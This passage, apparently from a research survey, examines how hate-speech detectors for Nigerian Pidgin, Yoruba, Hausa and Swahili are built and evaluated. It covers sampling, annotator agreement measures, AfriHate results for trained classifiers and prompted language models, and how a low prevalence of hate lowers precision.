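Tonneau and colleagues avoided some of this bias by taking up to four tweets for each pairing of a hate word with a community's name, so no single slur could dominate. For each community, they also added 50 random tweets that mentioned it, with or without a slur, because a classifier might otherwise have learned to treat the word "Igbo" itself as a sign of hate.

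Active learning lets a model choose which posts people should label next. Tonneau and colleagues first trained a classifier on 1,607 tweets from their keyword search. In each round, the classifier scored 100 million unlabelled tweets, annotators labelled 100 of those with high scores, and the team retrained the classifier with them included. After 25 rounds they had 2,405 usable tweets, about a quarter of them hateful. Of the hateful ones, 72.5% contained none of the original keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample. Classifiers trained on these more varied tweets also ranked hate better in the random sample, even with the same amount of training data and balance of classes.

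However, a model can only find hate that resembles what it has already learned. Tonneau and colleagues used a model pre-trained on English, which may have made it worse at finding hate in other languages. Text in Pidgin alone made up 3.6% of the combined keyword and active-learning samples, about half its share of random traffic. Text mixing English and Pidgin made up 11%, compared with 1.5% of random traffic. The keywords also affected these shares, so the model may not be the main cause. Muhammad and colleagues consider active learning unsuitable for labelling hate speech in under-resourced African languages.

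Active learning is safer for training data than for test data. If one model picks the test posts, any hate it misses never enters the test set, so similar models will appear to have high recall. Tonneau and colleagues reduced this problem in one of their test sets by pooling 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten models, although the set would still lack any hate that all ten missed.

Communities can also supply text directly, for example by forwarding abuse they have received to a tipline. This can include private messages that no public search would find, but the sample is biased by who takes part and what they choose to send. Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse asked 66 Hausa speakers to define sexism and give everyday examples, but only 12.9% of the participants were women. One example, which translates as "Women's advice is not accepted", is clearly prejudiced, but women might have supplied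 more of the threats and sexual comments that they receive.

Collections of reported abuse also contain few harmless messages. They can be used to measure how much abuse a detector misses, but measuring over-flagging requires neutral posts from another source, which may differ in style. In the Hausa sexism dataset, the sexist examples came from the survey and from translated English, while the non-sexist ones came from a different Hausa dataset. A classifier might therefore separate the two classes partly by style, without learning much about sexism.

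Translating labelled English text provides test examples quickly, but the labels may be wrong in the new setting. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that Americans can call a friend "dawg", but calling someone a dog in Kenya is disrespectful. The translated text may also name the wrong targets. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) replaced generic references in its test prompts with Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups before translating the prompts into Yoruba and Pidgin.

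Machine translation adds errors, including to machine-translated benchmarks for chatbots. According to *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language*, systems including Google Translate frequently mistranslated offensive Hausa terms, mainly by translating them too literally. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favours an outdated form of Sheng, and Tanzanians found that it favours Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. Human translators can avoid many of these mistakes, but their sentences are likely to be tidier than real posts, with regular spelling and little code-mixing.

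Synthetic text, which a language model writes, is even cheaper. Tonneau and colleagues suggest it as a future source of more varied training examples but did not try it. It could help with rare types of abuse, provided that native speakers check every example. It is riskier as test data, because a model that writes poor Yoruba will also write poor Yoruba insults, which a detector built on a similar model may catch unusually easily.

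Until more random samples exist, an evaluator will probably have to combine several of these methods. It helps to record the platform, date and collection method for every post and to report scores for each method separately. If a detector catches 90% of the abuse found by keyword search but only 50% of the abuse that volunteers sent in, it probably depends too much on the keywords.

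## Labelling the text and handling disagreement among annotators

The labels on the collected posts depend on who the annotators are, how many of them read each post and what happens when they disagree.

### Who does the labelling

Researchers working on English often hire annotators through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Muhammad and colleagues found these sites impractical for AfriHate because they lacked annotators for African languages. The team recruited and trained native speakers, and put one native speaker per language in charge of quality. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, cites a study in which amateurs still labelled more text as hate speech than experts did after both groups had been trained.

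The same three people labelled all the Hausa tweets, and another three labelled all the Pidgin ones. Four people labelled every Yoruba tweet. Swahili had five annotators, three of whom labelled each tweet. With teams this small, one person's habits can affect a whole dataset. If one Pidgin annotator treated every insult to a politician as hate, only one of the other two would have to agree for such a tweet to count as hateful.

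*HERDPhobia* (2022) and NaijaHate both use three labels per text, a common choice. More labels would show more clearly how far opinions differ, but they cost more and expose more people to abuse. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 25 Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets and found that only six came with an agreement figure for that language. In at least one case, the figure was missing because annotators were being spared repeated exposure to abusive text. That is a good reason, but without the figure, users of the data cannot judge how reliable the labels are.

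### AfriHate's agreement scores

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of label pairs that match. If three people label a tweet, there are three pairs. When all three people agree, all three pairs match, and when two agree, one pair does. But people who label at random also agree sometimes, so researchers usually correct for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

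Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Muhammad and colleagues used free-marginal kappa, which treats every class as equally likely, so chance agreement with three classes is one third. The last column of the table converts their kappas back into the share of matching pairs.

| Language | Annotators in total | Annotators per tweet | Pre-selected tweets | Free-marginal kappa | Matching pairs |
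|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 83% |
| Yoruba | 4 | 4 | No | 0.68 | 79% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.65 | 77% |
| Swahili | 5 | 3 | No | 0.55 | 70% |

Two annotators gave different labels to a Swahili tweet about 30% of the time, but to a Hausa tweet only about 17% of the time. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the high agreement on Hausa tweets to pre-selection. People tend to pick obvious cases, which later annotators will also agree on, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that abuse is easier to recognise in Hausa.

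In AfriHate, the average kappa is 0.73 for the eight languages with pre-selection and 0.58 for the seven without it. But seven of the eight pre-selected languages had only three annotators in total, while the others had between four and eleven. Three people who label everything may develop shared habits, so the effect of pre-selection can't be separated from that of a small team. Pidgin had both pre-selection and a small team, yet its kappa is slightly below that of Yoruba, which had no pre-selection.

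Other Swahili datasets report similar agreement. Onuoha and colleagues found that agreement on a set of political tweets rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds, and *ALTO* (2026), a dataset of gendered abuse, reports 0.553 for whether Swahili content is gendered. But the *ALTO* figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which calculates chance agreement differently from AfriHate's kappa, so its closeness to AfriHate's 0.55 means little.

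### Why agreement statistics are not interchangeable

Two measures of agreement give different results for the same NaijaHate labels. Tonneau and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 90% of the tweets, two of the three agreed on 9.5%, and all three disagreed on 0.5%. When only two annotators agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the share of matching pairs across all tweets is 0.90 + 0.095 ÷ 3, or about 0.932.

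With chance agreement at 0.333, free-marginal kappa is (0.932 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333), or about 0.90. However, Tonneau and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7.

In alpha, chance agreement depends on how often each label occurs. About 89% of the NaijaHate tweets are neutral. If two people labelled tweets at random but each used "neutral" 89% of the time, they would both choose it for about 79% of the tweets (0.89 × 0.89). Accidental matches on the rarer labels bring chance agreement to about 0.80. Alpha is therefore (0.932 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80), or about 0.66, which rounds to the reported figure.

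| Measure | Chance agreement | Result for NaijaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | Not considered | 0.93 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | About 0.80 | 0.7 |

Random labelling would produce mismatches in about 20% of pairs, while the annotators had mismatches in about 7%. Alpha measures the share of chance disagreement that the annotators avoided, which here is roughly two thirds. Agreement on obviously neutral tweets adds little to alpha, so it depends mostly on the rare hateful and offensive ones. This makes it more informative for a test of hate detection than a kappa of 0.90, which is raised by the many neutral tweets.

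Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, it is very sensitive to the mix of tweets. In NaijaHate's random sample, about 98.2% of tweets are neutral, so chance agreement would be about 0.965. Annotators whose labels matched in 98% of pairs would get an alpha of only about 0.42. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled 540,000 tweets gathered without keyword searches, and write that human annotators agree only moderately at the boundary between hate and other text. A low alpha on such a sample wouldn't necessarily mean that its annotators did worse than AfriHate's Swahili team, whose kappa was 0.55.

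Fleiss' kappa, another measure corrected for chance, can stand in for Krippendorff's alpha on large samples. The two are then nearly identical because they estimate chance agreement in almost the same way. *GENDIS* (2026), a set of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, gives both statistics, and both were 0.79 on whether a Kenyan comment concerned gender.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 for AfriHate's Hausa data, compared with the free-marginal kappa of 0.75. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.65 covers 8,172 tweets and the 0.75 covers 6,644, but the choice of statistic is enough to explain a gap of this size.

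Dataset publishers can avoid the confusion by reporting, for each class, how often all, most or none of the annotators agreed. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they need. A single kappa for the whole dataset doesn't show whether annotators agreed on the hateful tweets, which are usually the reason for the test.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions, a poor labelling process or tired annotators. Agreement on the Swahili labels rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds, which suggests that part of the original disagreement was avoidable, although annotators can also learn to imitate each other. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tries to separate real ambiguity from the effects of fatigue and scheduling in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Similar work on abuse in the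 four languages would be useful.

Onuoha and colleagues interpret low agreement as evidence that the categories are bad, rather than the annotators. Their main example is the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset labelled by local fact-checkers, where kappa for Swahili was only 0.13. The fact-checkers had to decide whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, on a scale designed for comparing countries, and those distinctions plausibly made little sense to them. But the categories can't be the whole explanation, because AfriHate used one set of three classes for both Hausa and Swahili, and agreement was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili.

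Annotators also disagree when the text is ambiguous. A short tweet may not show whether the writer is joking, quoting someone or attacking a group. *HERDPhobia* includes an example that its three annotators could not agree on for this reason. Hard cases appear to be much more common near the boundary between hateful and other tweets than among tweets in general. In NaijaHate, only 1 of the 30,000 random tweets had no majority label, compared with 95 of the 2,500 that a model had selected as likely to be hateful or offensive.

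Clearer rules can help annotators agree on how to label an ambiguous tweet, but they don't resolve what it means. Under NaijaHate's guidelines, for example, annotators label a tweet offensive if its use of a hate word is ambiguous and they can imagine someone taking offence. A detector that labels such a tweet neutral therefore isn't making the same kind of error as one that misses a threat.

The remaining disagreement reflects real differences between people, and there is good evidence for this in English. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites findings that women were more likely than men to label a possibly sexist post as sexist, and that people unfamiliar with African American English were more likely to label text in it as racist. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared the labels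 that annotators in several countries gave to English posts. Annotators from culturally distant countries agreed significantly less than randomly formed groups did.

It is reasonable to assume that annotators' region, ethnicity, gender and politics affect how they label Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili text, but this is still an assumption. Someone from Kano and someone from Lagos may well read *aboki* differently, and supporters and opponents of Biafra may disagree about a joke on the subject. Muhammad and colleagues give no agreement figures by annotators' background, and the AfriHate data identifies annotators only by anonymous numbers.

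To measure these differences, several people from each group need to label the same posts, so that researchers can compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. NaijaHate's annotators were a Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yoruba woman. If the Yoruba woman labelled more tweets as hateful than the Igbo man did, the cause could be ethnicity, gender, politics or personality. A Swahili test would also need annotators from both Kenya and Tanzania, because words such as *shoga* are used differently in the two countries.

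### Majority voting and ties

Most datasets have one label per text, which researchers choose by majority vote. If two annotators mark a tweet as abusive and one marks it as neutral, the final label is "abusive". The method is simple and filters out many careless mistakes, but it also removes every minority opinion, even when the outvoted annotator is the only one from the group under attack.

If the annotators all choose different labels, researchers usually leave the text out. NaijaHate lost about 4% of its model-selected tweets this way. The loss is small, but it removes some of the hardest cases, so detectors will perform slightly better on the test than in use.

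Four annotators can also split two against two. According to Belay and colleagues, AfriHate resolved such ties in favour of "hate" in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yoruba. Two votes out of four are therefore enough to label a Yoruba tweet hateful, while a Swahili tweet needs two out of three. The rule doesn't settle a tie between "abusive" and "neutral".

This rule can be justified if missing hate is worse than over-flagging, but it changes what a score means. Suppose 30 of the 100 hateful tweets in a Yoruba test set were ties between "hate" and "abusive", and a detector labelled all 30 as abusive. Its recall on hate could not exceed 70%, even though half the annotators agreed with it on each of those tweets. The figure of 30 is hypothetical, and the real number of ties could be much lower. But AfriHate has only 150 hateful Yoruba tweets, and Belay and colleagues found that about 24%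 of the Yoruba tweets in their data lacked unanimous labels, so even a small share of ties could affect the score.

For Hausa and Pidgin, Muhammad and colleagues counted the pre-selection as a fourth label alongside those of the three annotators. It is unclear whether this label counted as a vote for "hateful" or for "abusive". The individual labels are public, so an evaluator can recalculate the results without pre-selection votes or tied tweets and see whether the ranking of detectors changes.

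### Training on groups of annotators

Belay and colleagues try to keep minority opinions in the training data by grouping annotators who label similarly. They tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion.

One way to handle disagreement is to group annotators who label texts similarly. Cohen's kappa measures how well each pair of annotators agrees on the texts both have labelled. One minus kappa gives the distance between them, so annotators who agree often are close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the annotators into clusters, usually three. The majority label within each cluster becomes that cluster's label, and an additional annotator breaks any tie. A text can therefore keep several labels, up to one per cluster.

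Eleven people labelled the Pidgin sentiment tweets, but one supplied 46.3% of the labels that Belay and colleagues counted and another only 3.9%. A model trained on the second person's labels alone would have little to learn from, so grouping annotators might help. The method put the eleven into three clusters, although one still had only 1,266 labels, compared with 9,736 and 8,208 for the others.

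Belay and colleagues then fine-tuned AfroXLMR in three ways. The ensemble approach uses a separate model for each cluster, the multi-label approach uses one model to predict all the clusters' labels together, and the multitask approach uses one shared model with a separate output layer for each cluster. All three combine the clusters' predictions by majority vote. The baseline is a model trained on ordinary majority labels. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs.

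| Data | Majority baseline | Ensemble | Multi-label | Multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa hate speech | 48.2 | 35.9 | 83.2 | 77.3 |
| Yoruba hate speech | 61.7 | 58.5 | 83.3 | 63.1 |
| Pidgin sentiment | 23.5 | 51.4 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| Pidgin emotion | 48.4 | 43.0 | 48.1 | 47.6 |

Across 13 hate speech datasets, the baseline averaged 61.2 and multitask training averaged 73.9. There are no hate speech results for Pidgin or Swahili. Swahili appears only as an emotion dataset, which has a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 and no scores.

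The large gains for Hausa and Yoruba hate speech must come from modelling annotators individually, the approach that clustering was supposed to replace, so they are not evidence for clustering. When every annotator has labelled every text, the method skips clustering and treats each person as a separate cluster. This was the case for both hate speech datasets, with three annotators for Hausa and four for Yoruba. Pidgin sentiment does test clustering, and its multi-label score rose from 50.0 with individual annotators to 71.8 with clusters. In Yoruba sentiment, the same comparison gave a rise of only 1.7 points.

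The baselines also look too weak. The Pidgin sentiment baseline of 23.5 is almost exactly what a program would score by labelling every tweet negative, since 55% of them are. The Hausa baseline of 48.2 is far below the 81.5 Muhammad and colleagues got from the same type of model with ordinary majority labels. Muhammad and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data, while Belay and colleagues trained for three. The datasets also differ, since about 1% of tweets are hateful in the version Belay and colleagues used, compared with 5.2% in the published AfriHate figures. Still, the best new Hausa score is less than two points above a normally trained baseline, so most of the apparent gain may be due to undertraining the baseline.

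The Yoruba score of 83.3 is hard to interpret for another reason. Belay and colleagues write that the model performs poorly on the hate class, which makes up only 5% of the Yoruba data. But a macro F1 of 83.3 over three classes requires an F1 of at least 50 on hate, even if the other two classes are perfect. If the model scored about 84 on abuse and 81 on neutral text, as the AfriHate model did, it would need about 85 on hate. The comment may refer to one of the weaker approaches, and scores for each class would show whether it does. The Hausa test set has a similar problem, because it contains only about 20 hateful tweets but the hate class accounts for a third of the macro F1.

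A more basic problem is that Belay and colleagues want to preserve opinions that majority voting discards, but they score every model by how well its final vote matches the majority label. Suppose two annotators call a tweet neutral and a third calls it abusive. A model that predicts all three opinions correctly scores the same on that tweet as one that predicts "neutral" for everybody. The scores can show that individual labels help a model predict the majority, which would be useful, but not that it represents the minority any better. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that future work should try other targets, such as the share of annotators who chose each label.

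An evaluator can use AfriHate's individual labels to compare the predicted share of "hateful" votes with the actual share for each tweet. A simpler option is to report results separately for tweets on which annotators agreed and tweets on which they split. A detector that misses tweets every annotator labelled hateful is clearly making mistakes, but if it fails only on split tweets, its output may still match one annotator's label.

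## Comparing trained classifiers with prompted language models

AfriHate offers the most useful comparison for Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili, because Muhammad and colleagues tested trained classifiers and prompted language models on the same labelled tweets.

### The models and their overall scores

Of the four models the team fine-tuned, AfroXLMR-76L did best on average. It is a version of AfroXLMR whose pre-training covered all 15 AfriHate languages. The team trained one copy on each language and another on all of them together.

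The team also tried SetFit, a method for training on a handful of examples. SetFit starts from a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It adjusts this model until examples with the same label get similar numbers and examples with different labels get dissimilar ones, then trains a simple classifier on the numbers.

The prompted models were GPT-4o and nine open models with 0.4 to 70 billion parameters. One of the five prompts asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and the other four asked only for a label.

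The table gives macro F1. SetFit, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, the best open model on average, each had 20 labelled examples.

| Language | AfroXLMR-76L, one language | AfroXLMR-76L, all 15 | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B | SetFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 65.4 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Hausa | 81.5 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Yoruba | 57.4 | 59.4 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| Swahili | Misprinted | 89.5 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 74.9 |

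The AfroXLMR-76L scores come from single runs and the GPT-4o scores from a single prompt, so a gap of two or three points means little. AfroXLMR-76L scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o in Hausa and six points higher in Swahili, while GPT-4o scores at least 12 points higher in Yoruba. The two score almost the same in Pidgin. Gemma, which anyone can download and run, matches GPT-4o in Pidgin and Hausa and comes close to it in Swahili.

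The open models depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. Gemma's macro F1 in Hausa was 29 with no examples, 55 with five and 60 with 20. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, scored only 7 in Hausa without examples. Its accuracy was 10.5%, roughly the share of hateful tweets in the test set, so it probably labelled almost every tweet hateful. The same pattern appears in Pidgin and Yoruba. Five examples raised its Hausa macro F1 to 35, which is still too low to be useful.

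### Errors in the published tables

The conference version of AfriHate keeps several errors from the preprint that Muhammad and colleagues released in January 2025, and one of them is why the table above has no Swahili score for the single-language AfroXLMR-76L. AfriHate gives this model the same four scores in Swahili and Igbo, to two decimal places. The scores probably belong to Igbo, because weighting the class scores by class size gives about 89 for Igbo, compared with 90 in another table, but about 87 for Swahili, compared with 92 in that table. *AfroXLMR-Social* (Belay, Azime and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 91.5 for the closely related AfroXLMR on AfriHate's Swahili tweets, so the missing score is probably around 90.

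In their text, Muhammad and colleagues give averages of 78.2 for the model trained on all languages and 70.8 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. Both averages leave out Swahili, and including it raises them to 79.0 and 71.7.

More importantly, neither figure seems to be a macro F1. The 78.2 comes from a table that gives the model 74 in Yoruba, where its macro F1 is 59. That table apparently weights each class by its size, which hides the model's failure on hate. GPT-4o's overall scores seem to be weighted too. In Twi it scored 86 on abuse, 54 on hate and 48 on neutral text. The average of these is 63, but the table of overall results has 76, which is the average weighted by class size. The conclusion about GPT-4o is less certain because its overall results average five prompts and its class scores come from one.

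Recalculating macro F1 from the published class scores gives averages of 74.3 for the trained model and 68.0 for GPT-4o, so the trained model still leads by about six points. But the gap between GPT-4o and the open models is smaller than it looks, because the open models' published scores already appear to be macro F1. Only their Swahili column in the main table contains accuracy instead. The appendix gives their Swahili F1 scores, including the 81.2 for Gemma cited above.

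### Scores on hate speech alone

The differences are larger when only the hate class counts. The table adds isiZulu, which has about as few hateful tweets as Yoruba.

| Language | AfroXLMR-76L, one language | AfroXLMR-76L, all 15 | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 53 | 49 | 57 |
| Hausa | 80 | 73 | 41 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| Swahili | Misprinted | 88 | 80 |
| isiZulu | 69 | 80 | 68 |

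The trained model and GPT-4o have similar average scores on hate, but both vary widely by language. The model trained on all 15 languages averages 67 and ranges from 12 in Yoruba to 91 in Igbo. GPT-4o averages 62 and ranges from 38 in isiXhosa to 82 in Kinyarwanda. GPT-4o scores higher than the trained model in five languages, including Pidgin and Yoruba.

An average over classes can be just as misleading. In Pidgin, the single-language model and GPT-4o nearly tie on average, but the single-language model leads by 14 points on abuse (71 against 57), while GPT-4o has smaller leads on hate and neutral text. The single-language model is therefore the better choice for filtering insults.

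In Hausa, GPT-4o's main problem was labelling too many tweets hateful. If the test set has about 100 hateful tweets, the two-decimal scores are precise enough to estimate the counts behind them. The single-language model's score of 80.45 is consistent with labelling about 79 tweets hateful, 72 of them correctly. GPT-4o's score of 40.77 is possible only if it labelled about 160 or more tweets hateful, at most roughly a third of them correctly. It still found at least 53 of the hateful tweets.

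It may have over-flagged because 20 examples were too few to show how the labellers distinguished hate from abuse. The same three people labelled all the Hausa tweets, so a model trained on thousands of their labels could learn that distinction. GPT-4o's average over the five prompts barely changed in Hausa between no examples and 20 (57 to 58), although it rose from 74 to 85 in Swahili. This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require labels from a new group of Hausa speakers.

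The trained model may have failed in Yoruba because it had too little data, since the test set left at most 50 hateful tweets for training and tuning. Its F1 of 6.9 is what a model would get if it labelled 16 tweets hateful and was right about four. GPT-4o must have correctly identified at least 44 hateful tweets. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that prompting may work better where hateful training examples are scarce.

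But isiZulu has only 147 hateful tweets, split in the same way, and the same model scored 69 on them. It scored 31 on Somali's 388. So the number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

One possible reason is that the hateful isiZulu tweets are more uniform. Nearly all their recorded targets are ethnic, while the Yoruba targets also include politics, religion, gender and a large "other" group. If many isiZulu tweets repeat the same few slurs, about 40 training examples could be enough. But the target counts are only a rough guide, since they include 241 ethnic targets for those 147 tweets.

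The isiZulu labels may also be more consistent. Annotators pre-selected likely abuse and reached a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.68 in Yoruba and 0.46 in Somali, where there was no pre-selection. Muhammad and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

The choice of model also matters. AfriTeVa V2, another of the four fine-tuned models, scored 80 in Yoruba on the table that weights classes by size, while AfroXLMR-76L scored 72. If the two did equally well on abuse and neutral text, AfriTeVa V2 would need an F1 of nearly 60 on hate to produce that gap. Muhammad and colleagues write that AfriBERTa was best in Yoruba because it splits African words more sensibly, but AfriBERTa scored only 72 in their table.

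In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay and colleagues continued AfroXLMR's pre-training on unlabelled posts and news, including about 76,000 Yoruba sentences, before fine-tuning it on AfriHate. Its macro F1 in Yoruba rose from 53.4 to 77.9 with no additional labels. A model that does well on abuse and neutral text but finds almost no hate would score about 54, so the extra text probably taught AfroXLMR to recognise hate it had been missing.

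But the score fell back to 54.8 when the team added another round of pre-training, on unlabelled text from an emotion dataset. With so few hateful examples, small changes in training may determine whether the model learns the class. Anyone who trains a Yoruba classifier on this data should repeat the training several times and check the hate score each time. Extra pre-training made little difference in Hausa and Swahili, where scores were already high, and raised Pidgin from 64.9 to 67.6.

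Pidgin is difficult for a different reason, since it has more than a thousand hateful tweets but no system in the table does well on them. More labels of the same kind may not help much, because the boundary between hate and abuse in the data could be inconsistent. Some of the "Pidgin" is also really English, including the tweet that Muhammad and colleagues chose as their example.

### What newer models have changed

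GPT-4o was released in 2024, so its scores mainly show what prompting could do then. No AfriHate results appear to have been published for chat models released in 2025 or 2026.

*AfroBench*, a benchmark by Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), includes AfriHate in its later revisions. GPT-4o scored 63.5 on AfriHate without examples and 69.3 with five. Examples especially helped distinguish hate from abuse. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro first labelled a Yoruba tweet calling Igbo people brainless as abuse, apparently because of the insult, but changed its answer to hate after seeing five examples.

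On McGill NLP's leaderboard, *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro still lead the full benchmark. Ojo and colleagues added GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 only to a cheaper version, which has no hate speech task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) uses that version, so its comparison of those two models does not measure abuse detection.

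*AfroXLMR-Social* reports an average of 68.8 for its adapted model, compared with 63.5 for GPT-4o prompted without examples. GPT-4o reached 69.3 with five examples, which would erase the adapted model's lead. The scores come from different teams and may not use quite the same average.

Gemini Embedding, a newer Google model, does have AfriHate scores, but it is an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for other software to classify. In *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025), it scored 52 in Hausa, 56 in Yoruba and 74 in Swahili, about the same as SetFit with 20 examples.

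The closest test of a newer chat model on one of the four languages covers sexism detection in Hausa. Muhammad, Hassan and Inuwa-Dutse report an F1 of 0.86 for GPT-5 prompted with five examples and 0.84 for XLM-R, a multilingual model they fine-tuned. This gap is much smaller than the one between trained classifiers and GPT-4o on Hausa hate speech. However, the task may be easier because it has only two classes and the sexist and non-sexist texts come from different sources. GPT-5's score also fell to 0.73 with ten examples. More examples should not normally hurt that much, so the result may depend on which examples the team chose, or the test set may be too small to give stable scores.

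A 2026 study of Twitter moderation by Tonneau and colleagues suggests that newer models have not solved the problem, although none of its eight languages is from sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, caught most hate only by also flagging a great deal of other text.

Current models would probably beat GPT-4o on AfriHate, since newer models have generally improved in African languages. It is unknown whether they have closed the 40-point gap on Hausa hate speech. Testing them would cost little because the Hausa test set has only 1,049 tweets.

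### When to train, when to prompt and when to combine them

Labelled data is the main constraint on training. A small model can do well in Hausa with fewer than 250 hateful tweets for training and tuning, but about 50 may not be enough in Yoruba. The Pidgin results are a reason not to treat any number as a guarantee. Lisalitsa also found poor performance on the rarer classes in the newer Swahili dataset, and attributed it to class imbalance and subtle wording such as sarcasm and metaphor.

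Prompting a language model takes far fewer labelled posts than training a classifier. Twenty examples are enough for a prompt, but measuring recall on hate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 hateful posts. An operator who can get these labels should test both approaches before paying for a full training set.

Most of the cost of a trained classifier comes at the start, in labelling, and running it is cheap. Training need not be expensive either, since *AfriGuard* (2026), a paper on AI safety in African languages, describes fine-tuning language models on a single data-centre GPU per run. With a prompted model, the operator pays for every post, and the model has to process the definitions and all 20 examples each time. Ojo and colleagues paid about $2,500 to run GPT-4o on their whole benchmark, and about the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is affordable for a test, but a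 platform that checks millions of posts a day would have to keep paying.

Another reason to train a classifier is that a fine-tuned model gives the same score to the same post until someone retrains it, whereas a prompted model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt. Ojo and colleagues found GPT-4o very sensitive to the prompt on hate speech. They report each model's best result from five prompts so that no model is at a disadvantage, but an operator has to choose a prompt before knowing which will work best on new posts. It is safer to choose the prompt using one set of labelled posts and report its score on another. If a company replaces the model behind its service, the operator should repeat the test.

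A trained classifier also gives each post a score, so an operator can sort posts and decide how many to check. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave each tweet only a label. An operator could ask a prompted model for a number, but would have to check that higher numbers mean more hate.

The two approaches can be combined fairly well. A small classifier can score all the traffic, a larger model can give a second opinion on high-scoring posts, and people can make the final decision. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes a version without the larger model. The researchers used NaijaXLM-T, a classifier built on Nigerian social media text, to find Nigerian users who engaged in ethnic hate. A user qualified by posting, sharing or liking at least two posts that scored over 0.9 for hate and over 0.5 for targeting an ethnic group. People checked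 50 of these users and confirmed about 80%. Requiring two posts reduces the harm from a single classifier mistake, but the check doesn't measure how many hateful users the classifier missed.

The same weakness affects any system that filters in stages, because later stages never receive the posts that an earlier stage has cleared. If the Yoruba classifier sent GPT-4o only the posts it labelled hateful, the system would miss nearly all the hate. Sending every post labelled abusive or hateful might work much better, if the classifier usually mistakes hate for abuse rather than for neutral text. The published scores don't show which mistake is more common, so an operator would need to count both.

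Among the models tested on the AfriHate tweets, the sensible choice depends on the language. Trained classifiers are clearly better in Hausa and somewhat better in Swahili. GPT-4o was the safer option in Yoruba, where it scored only three points lower on abuse and one point lower on neutral text than the single-language model. In Pidgin, a trained model for abuse, with a prompted model to check possible hate, is worth trying, though neither detects hate accurately enough to remove posts without human review.

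## Checking performance at real-world rates and on other platforms

A detector usually scores lower on a platform's whole traffic than on a test set rich in hate, such as AfriHate. This is partly because hateful posts are rarer in the full traffic, which lowers precision even if the detector works just as well, and partly because the posts differ from those in the test set.

### How rarity lowers precision

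Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of other posts (its false-alarm rate). The table shows its results on 100,000 posts as the share of hateful posts changes.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 99% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% | 0.57 |
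| 0.16% | 128 | 998 | 11% | 0.20 |

The last row uses the rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Nigerian Twitter for NaijaHate. Only 160 of the 100,000 posts are hateful, and the classifier catches 128 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,840, so about eight in nine of its flags are wrong. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

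For half of its flags to be right at this prevalence, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 780 harmless posts.

The best Hausa classifier on AfriHate probably caught about 72 of 100 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged seven of roughly 950 others. If 0.16% of Hausa posts were hateful and both error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from about 91% to about 14%.

The real figure could be higher or lower, and measuring it requires a random sample of ordinary traffic. About a third of the Hausa tweets in AfriHate are abusive, and these are easy to confuse with hate. Ordinary traffic contains many more greetings, jokes and football scores, so the false-alarm rate might fall. But hate in ordinary traffic is more varied than hate found by keyword, so recall might fall too.

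### NaijaHate's selected and random tweets

NaijaHate contains 35,976 labelled tweets in four samples:

| Sample | Tweets | Hateful | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
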